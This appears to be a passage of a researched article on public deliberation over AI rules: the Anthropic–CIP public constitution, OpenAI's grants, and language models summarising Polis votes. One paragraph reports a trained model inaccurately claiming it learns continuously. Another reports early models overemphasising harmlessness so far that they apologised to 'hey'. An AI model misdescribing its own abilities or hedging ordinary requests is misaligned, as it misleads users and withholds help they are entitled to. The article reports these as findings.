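| Harmlessness or harmfulness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public constitution evidently did not damage the model's general abilities. The last row is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues label it "harmfulness" in their table but "harmlessness" in the text, where they call the difference only just statistically significant and then describe it as a difference in helpfulness. Anthropic had reported no significant difference in an earlier blog post. Whichever label is correct, the gap is small. On the usual Elo scale, 22 points means that raters would choose one model over the other about 53 times in 100.

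The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question does not give enough information to answer it. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, with especially large reductions for disability and physical appearance. The researchers suggest that the accessibility principle may explain the result for disability. But no public principle mentions physical appearance, so something else must have contributed. The public model may have declined to answer more often, which is the unbiased response to an unanswerable question. Because the experiment had only one model per constitution, it cannot show whether a different list of 75 well-meant principles would have had the same effect.

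The public model declined to answer more often on OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans. Its answers were two to three percentage points less representative than the other model's for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the principles about impartiality, which made the model more reluctant to give opinions. A model trained on the public's rules can therefore resemble the public less, but this is not necessarily a failure, since people may want a chatbot to stay neutral on politics instead of sharing their views.

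None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution, as the researchers acknowledge, and *C3AI* (2025) still described adherence to specific principles as uninvestigated. Two of the researchers instead wrote prompts designed to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public model, which had a principle against scary responses, refused to tell a scary story when asked for one. When asked whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to improve continuously, apparently because one principle favoured responses that indicate learning from mistakes. The other model correctly said that its knowledge was fixed by its training. These examples suggest that the principles did affect behaviour, including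 in ways that participants probably didn't intend.

The training process also limited the principles' effect. The team used the same prompts for both models. Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake" because a principle has little effect if few prompts raise its subject. Early versions of both models overemphasized harmlessness so much that they answered "hey" with an apology, until the engineers gave the harmlessness data less weight. Anthropic doubts that the team could have trained the models without close help from the developers of Constitutional AI. A public body repeating the experiment independently would face the same difficulty.

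### What reached Claude

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the public constitution, which told the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). Most of the other principles were the same as those the company had published in May 2023. Anthropic treated the public constitution as a source of suggestions and chose one that filled a gap in its own list, so the public had a much smaller role than writing the constitution.

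In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Anthropic says it asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on the text, and its announcement mentions no public vote or consultation. Willison (2026) noticed that the acknowledgements name fifteen outside contributors, two of them Catholic clergy. Polis is also less suited to the new format, because Anthropic now argues that models need to understand why they should behave in a certain way, and a Polis conversation produces short statements and vote counts, usually without reasons.

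### Alignment Assemblies

The Anthropic experiment was one of a series of CIP's Alignment Assemblies, exercises that bring groups of people together to say what they want from AI. The first was a pilot with OpenAI in June 2023, in which members of the US public ranked the AI risks that worried them most. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) mentions wiki-survey tools but does not name Polis. The ranking was supposed to inform OpenAI's tests of its models and its criteria for releasing them. OpenAI's January 2024 update on its public-input work does not mention the ranking.

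In Taiwan, Tang planned to hold alignment assemblies on Polis, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. In another ministry transcript, Cui describes a plan for vTaiwan to discuss the government's proposed AI law using Polis and Talk to the City, a tool that groups statements by their meaning. Both transcripts record plans, and neither shows that a vote changed the law, although some of vTaiwan's feedback on AI did reach the human rights commission.

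### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI had also asked the Polis team for help directly. *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and six colleagues met Megill at the company's offices in early May 2023. Megill later advised the company on using deliberation technology. Later in May, OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI should behave. *Democratic inputs to AI* (OpenAI, 2023) lists Polis, Wikipedia and Community Notes among its inspirations, but applicants were free to use other methods. OpenAI said that the results would not bind it and that it cared more about better processes than about the specific answers.

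One of the grants went to vTaiwan, the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used Polis to collect priorities for governing AI and Talk to the City to map them. The team recruited through newsletters, social media and personal contacts. Their international group came from 52 countries, but about half its members lived in the UK and about half worked in or around AI.

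Their results give reason for caution about the high agreement in the Anthropic experiment. In the open discussion of priorities, 307 of 389 statements (79%) reached at least 70% agreement. The team then asked a group of young people a narrower question, whether an AI's answers on matters such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights should vary with local law and culture, and only 2 of 51 statements reached that level. In a Taiwanese group discussing the same question, 43 of 75 did, so the choice of participants mattered as well as the question. Devine and colleagues still conclude that broad agreement about AI may not hold for specific decisions. Most of Anthropic's public principles are broad, and Huang and colleagues likewise concede that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

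The team sent its findings to OpenAI, but no decision depended on them. Devine and colleagues count this among the main differences from vTaiwan's usual process and urge future projects to connect deliberation to decisions. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports lessons from the ten projects, including that opinions often changed from day to day and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. It reports no change to a model, though OpenAI did announce a new "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its systems.

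That work led to a survey instead of another Polis conversation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to disagreements. Members of the public thus influenced the rules for models already in use, but by reviewing a text the company had written.

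## Can language models do part of the work, and is the result still deliberation?

Turning the results of a Polis conversation into something a mayor can use takes dozens of hours of skilled work. The analyst has to understand the statistics, know the topic and write for a general audience. Moderating the statements takes more time. In 2023 the Polis team and Anthropic tested how much of this work a language model could do. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes pilot experiments with Anthropic's Claude, mostly on the statements and votes from Bowling Green's 2018 conversation.

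### The 2023 experiments

Sorting statements into topics was the easiest task. The team first used a version of Claude that could take in only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so they fed it the statements in batches and merged the results. Claude returned five broad topics with narrower ones beneath them, such as housing and utilities under infrastructure. These topics matched the team's own reading of the conversation.

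Summaries were harder. In one early attempt, Claude wrote that a group mostly disagreed with comments about the opioid crisis, which doesn't explain what the group thought should happen. A newer version could process 100,000 tokens, enough for every statement and each group's votes. Its summary described one group as more progressive and the other as more conservative, named issues that divided them, such as LGBTQ rights and immigration, and listed the local improvements both supported. The team considered this far better, but nobody else judged the results, and the team did not count errors.

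Small and colleagues also asked Claude to write new statements that both groups might support. It produced six, one of which opened with the idea that everyone wanted a safe and thriving community. The researchers thought the six had the tone of real consensus statements, but never put them to voters, because that would have meant building the feature into the software. Five of the six exceed Polis's usual limit of 140 characters. Each also contains two sentences that make different points, so a vote to agree would not show which point the voter supported.

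Most surprisingly, a language model predicted missing votes with almost perfect calibration. The team gave it a participant's earlier votes and asked how likely that person was to agree with another statement. When a calibrated model gives a 90% chance of agreement, people agree about 90% of the time. The team's model was at least 90% confident in most cases, although some of that confidence may have come from statements that nearly everybody supports.

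A model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about a particular group. Suppose that 900 of those 1,000 predictions concern people with familiar combinations of views, and 100 concern people with unusual ones. If the people with familiar views agree in 860 cases and the people with unusual views in only 40, the total is still 900, so the calibration looks perfect even though the predictions for the minority are badly wrong. Small and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that any report using predicted votes should show the real votes beside them.

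The team firmly rejects using predictions to replace participants, on grounds of both ethics and performance. People who take part in a consultation learn what others think and may later lead something themselves, and the public might stop trusting the process if it found that simulated citizens had taken its place. The team also found reason for caution when it tested Claude for bias. Claude's votes on the Bowling Green statements were closer to those of the more progressive group. It also passed less often than that group did, although one might expect a model with no experience of the town to pass on many local questions.

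Later evidence supports the team's doubts about performance. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave language models descriptions of 640 imaginary Koreans and asked what position each person would take on eight policy questions. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the simulated share holding a position differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. In the 110 comparisons where the real survey showed one group more in favour of something than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction only 49 times.

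A person's own votes are better evidence than a demographic profile, which may explain why the 2023 predictions did so much better. But when Jang and colleagues built agents from the survey answers of 498 participants in a 2017 Korean deliberative poll on nuclear reactors, the agents did not reproduce the panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed. The simulated debates were misleading too. Agents often changed their minds, but in five of the six models tested, the groups' final opinions were nearly the same when agents could not see one another's arguments.

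The experiments also changed the Polis team's advice on moderation. The team had told conveners to remove duplicates and off-topic statements, but Small and colleagues now argued for removing only abuse, because they had seen moderators delete reasonable statements that challenged the convener's framing of the question. A language model could flag possible abuse for a human moderator, and better routing could stop people from seeing the same idea repeatedly. In the Anthropic experiment the same year, CIP still removed many statements as duplicates.

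### What Polis 2.0 includes

Megill launched Polis 2.0 at the civic-technology conference TICTeC in 2025, according to mySociety's *Q&A for ‘Tech for deliberation and participation’ TICTeC 2025 session*. The main addition in this version is a report that a language model writes while people are still voting. Wright, a New Zealand practitioner, shows the report in beta in a set of slides and presents it as a solution to slow analysis. Wright also warns that there will be fees for the new AI features.

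Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill give an example of these reports in *Polis 2.0*. They recruited more than 1,000 Americans to discuss AI, using quotas to match the population. Participants cast 87,317 votes on about 150 seed statements and 1,000 of their own, after human moderators had removed another 300. Polis found a group of 773 people who wanted many kinds of regulation and a group of 273 who were more optimistic about AI and a little more worried about government overreach. The report also identifies the topics participants considered most important, which an ordinary count of agreements cannot show.

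The slides include part of a consensus statement on jobs, written in the voice of the whole public ("We agree", "We see"). One sentence calls for companies that replace people with AI to help them retrain or give them fair severance pay. A number follows each claim, apparently referring to the participant's statement behind it. The numbers let a reader check each claim against the votes, which is a large improvement on the 2023 summaries. However, the average statement had only about 76 votes, perhaps 20 of them from the smaller group. The slides do not mention any vote on the combined text, so people who agreed with its separate parts might still reject the whole.

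Polis 2.0 thus uses language models to organise results by topic, write summaries and draft consensus text. The slides do not mention predicting votes or adding model-written statements to the cards that people vote on. The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* still answers "No" when asked whether Polis processes natural language. That remains true of the method that forms opinion groups from votes, but not of the new reports.

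### Three other ways to use a language model

Talk to the City, from the AI Objectives Institute, starts with free text instead of votes. A language model extracts the separate arguments from consultation responses or interview transcripts, and the software clusters similar ones and displays them on a map. *Talk to the City* describes a Taiwanese report on generative AI that people can read in English or Mandarin, and another that links arguments from activists in Michigan to the videos of their interviews. People can explain themselves at length, which Polis does not allow. But without votes, the size of a cluster shows only how often people raised a point, not how many agree with it.

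Grouping texts by meaning also has a technical weakness. Such tools commonly turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. Small and colleagues found that a statement and its opposite had almost identical embeddings. Software that relied only on embeddings could therefore put supporters and opponents of a policy in the same cluster. Separating them requires votes or a further check by a language model.

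Remesh, a commercial platform, combines text with votes. Participants answer an open question, then vote on a sample of one another's answers. The system estimates the missing votes from how people have voted so far and how similar the answers are in meaning. It can therefore estimate support for a new answer before many people have seen it, whereas Polis has to wait for votes. But the totals then include votes that nobody cast, which carries the same risk for people whose views do not follow the usual pattern.

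Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine goes furthest, because it writes a statement on behalf of a group. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who saw free and reasoned discussion as the source of legitimate public opinion. Tessler and colleagues tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the highest-ranked drafts. The members then rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system writes revised versions, and the members choose between them.

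*From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) notes that the research involved 5,734 participants in the UK and covered subjects such as Brexit and immigration. In the direct comparison, people preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, and their views tended to move closer together. The advantage was modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Participants never spoke to one another, so the experiment does not show how the machine compares with a good discussion.

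| | What people enter | What the machine computes | Who checks the output | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Polis | Short statements and votes | Opinion groups and agreement scores | Convener, who can compare it with the votes | A map and ranked statements |
| Talk to the City | Free text or interviews | Arguments and clusters of similar ones | Organisers and readers, through links to sources | A map of arguments with summaries |
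| Remesh | Answers and votes on a sample of them | Estimates of missing votes | Participants, but only for answers they vote on | Answers with estimated support |
| Habermas Machine | Opinions, rankings and criticisms | Drafts and predicted rankings | The group members themselves | One statement for the group |

With the Habermas Machine, participants say whether they accept the wording meant to represent them. Small and colleagues similarly wanted Polis to show each opinion group a short summary of its views and collect corrections. This is much harder with thousands of participants, few of whom return after their first visit, than with a small group.

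### Do the summaries represent people?

Two studies have tested summaries on people outside the teams that build these tools. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial in which Venkat showed each member of a nationally representative sample one of three summaries of the same kind of material. One summary came from Polis, one from computational social choice (the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into a collective decision), and one from an algorithm that selects arguments according to which ones conflict. Participants who saw the social-choice summary felt better represented than those who saw the Polis summary.

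This result is more about which statements are selected than how well anything is written. Several of Polis's top-ranked statements may repeat the same popular idea. A social-choice rule can instead select a set of statements that gives each sizeable part of the public something it supports. That may be why Venkat's participants preferred it, though people can feel represented without being represented accurately. If the result holds up, a better language model would not fix the problem, because it would still be summarising the wrong statements.

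The larger study, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), examines how well language models summarize people's opinions. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains opinions and ratings from 7,500 people in the US. For each of ten questions on technology, social media and public policy, 300 people wrote their views. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, turned these into 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary for how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was fit for use in policymaking.

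The researchers used most of these ratings to train a small model as an automatic judge, then used it to test 18 language models as summarisers. The summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions, and the order of the opinions also affected the results. The judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. Small differences between the 18 models are therefore unreliable, but a bias against minority positions that appears across many of them is harder to dismiss.

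This finding matters for Polis because a summary that leaves out the smaller group's position would undo the protection that group-informed consensus gives minorities, and the summary is the only document officials are likely to read. Unlike the free text in DeliberationBank, Polis votes show how many people hold each position, so a convener can check which group's main statements are missing from the report.

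### Is a pattern of votes a consensus?

Connor (2026), a linguistic anthropologist at Leiden University, raises a more basic objection in *Computing consensus*, arguing that Polis has changed what the word "consensus" means. For Habermas and many others, people achieve consensus by giving one another reasons. The makers of Polis treat it as a pattern that already exists among people's opinions and that an algorithm can find. Connor argues that once democracy is seen as an information-processing problem, a language model seems like the natural solution and political conflict seems like noise.

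The objection began with a user, Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. The association tried Polis once and then dropped it. He told Connor that the statements in the experiment were substantively unrelated, yet Polis still identified consensus among them. His association believed that consensus required people to meet and talk, and was building its own alternative. It also worried about data protection, since Polis is American. One association's experiment is little evidence of how often this happens, and Connor found no other public complaint like it, but the problem follows from grouping people by their votes alone.

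The developers left out replies for several reasons. In an early explanation, Polis' *Motivation*, they wrote that they wanted a conversation to stay coherent with millions of participants, and newcomers to be able to join at any time without facing a tangle of earlier arguments. At a 2022 conference, in remarks quoted by Connor, Megill added that most people on social media read without writing, so a few people produce most of the content, whereas voting takes so little effort that everyone can do it. The Computational Democracy Project reports about ten voters for every person who writes a statement.

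In a 2016 blog post, Megill gave a technical reason as well: removing replies produces a table of votes that machines can analyse well and people cannot. Connor treats the different explanations as a sign that the developers adjust their case to the audience, but the explanations are compatible, since a simple vote can be both easy for participants and convenient for an algorithm. None of them shows that voting can replace the exchange of reasons.

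Barry's *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies*, part of the organisation's own guidance, describes Polis as one step in a process, useful for choosing a topic or learning the range of opinion but unable to give final approval. Austria's climate assembly, for example, put its preliminary proposals to thousands of people on Polis before settling its recommendations. In Uruguay, 16,000 people used Polis to consider, topic by topic, a referendum that had combined 150 policy positions in a single yes-or-no vote. On this view, the Dutch association was right to want a meeting, and could have used the Polis results to set the agenda.

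The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that observers have asked whether Polis measures opinion or develops consensus, and leaves the question open. Participants can see some results while they vote, so the software may influence the opinions it measures.

Connor's objection to the word "consensus" applies to Polis with or without a language model. People can agree on twenty separate statements without agreeing on a plan, and voters do not have to explain their choices or give anything up. "Points of agreement" would be a more accurate name. Polis does allow limited exchange, because participants can respond to a statement by writing a better one, as people did in the Uber conversation, but whoever wrote the original may never see the response.

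The charge that Polis filters out political conflict is weaker, and some of Connor's evidence counts against it. The ten statements with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement on Polis in Bowling Green in 2018 included two criticisms of people with power. One complained that too many developers who stood to profit were making the decisions (143 people agreed and 4 disagreed). The other wanted officials with connections to a project to abstain from votes on it (509 agreed and 23 disagreed).

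The local details disappeared only when Claude wrote its six consensus statements. Connor compares these with ten written by residents, who mostly wrote about what the city should do and often named an industry, a utility or a road. Claude mostly wrote about what "we" should do or value, in terms that could apply to almost any town. Connor fears that such vague statements would win many votes and create an "illusion of consensus" that gives a government nothing to act on.

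The experiment was partly at fault, because Claude wrote the statements from a summary that had already lost the street names and the complaints. The 2025 consensus text on jobs includes a demand for retraining or severance pay, which shows that a report can keep some of the substance. Connor also gives the 2023 team too little credit for their plans to check Claude's work. They proposed showing summaries to participants, though they had not built the feature.

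The objection still applies more strongly to a model's text than to a ranked list. Anyone with the data can recount the votes on a participant's statement, but a consensus text combines many statements in words that no participant chose, and the model that wrote it has no stake in the town. Conveners could reduce the problem by having participants vote on each sentence of a draft as a separate statement, labelled as written by a model, and publishing only the sentences that every group supports. Small and colleagues expected the label to affect how people voted, so they suggested revealing it immediately after each vote.
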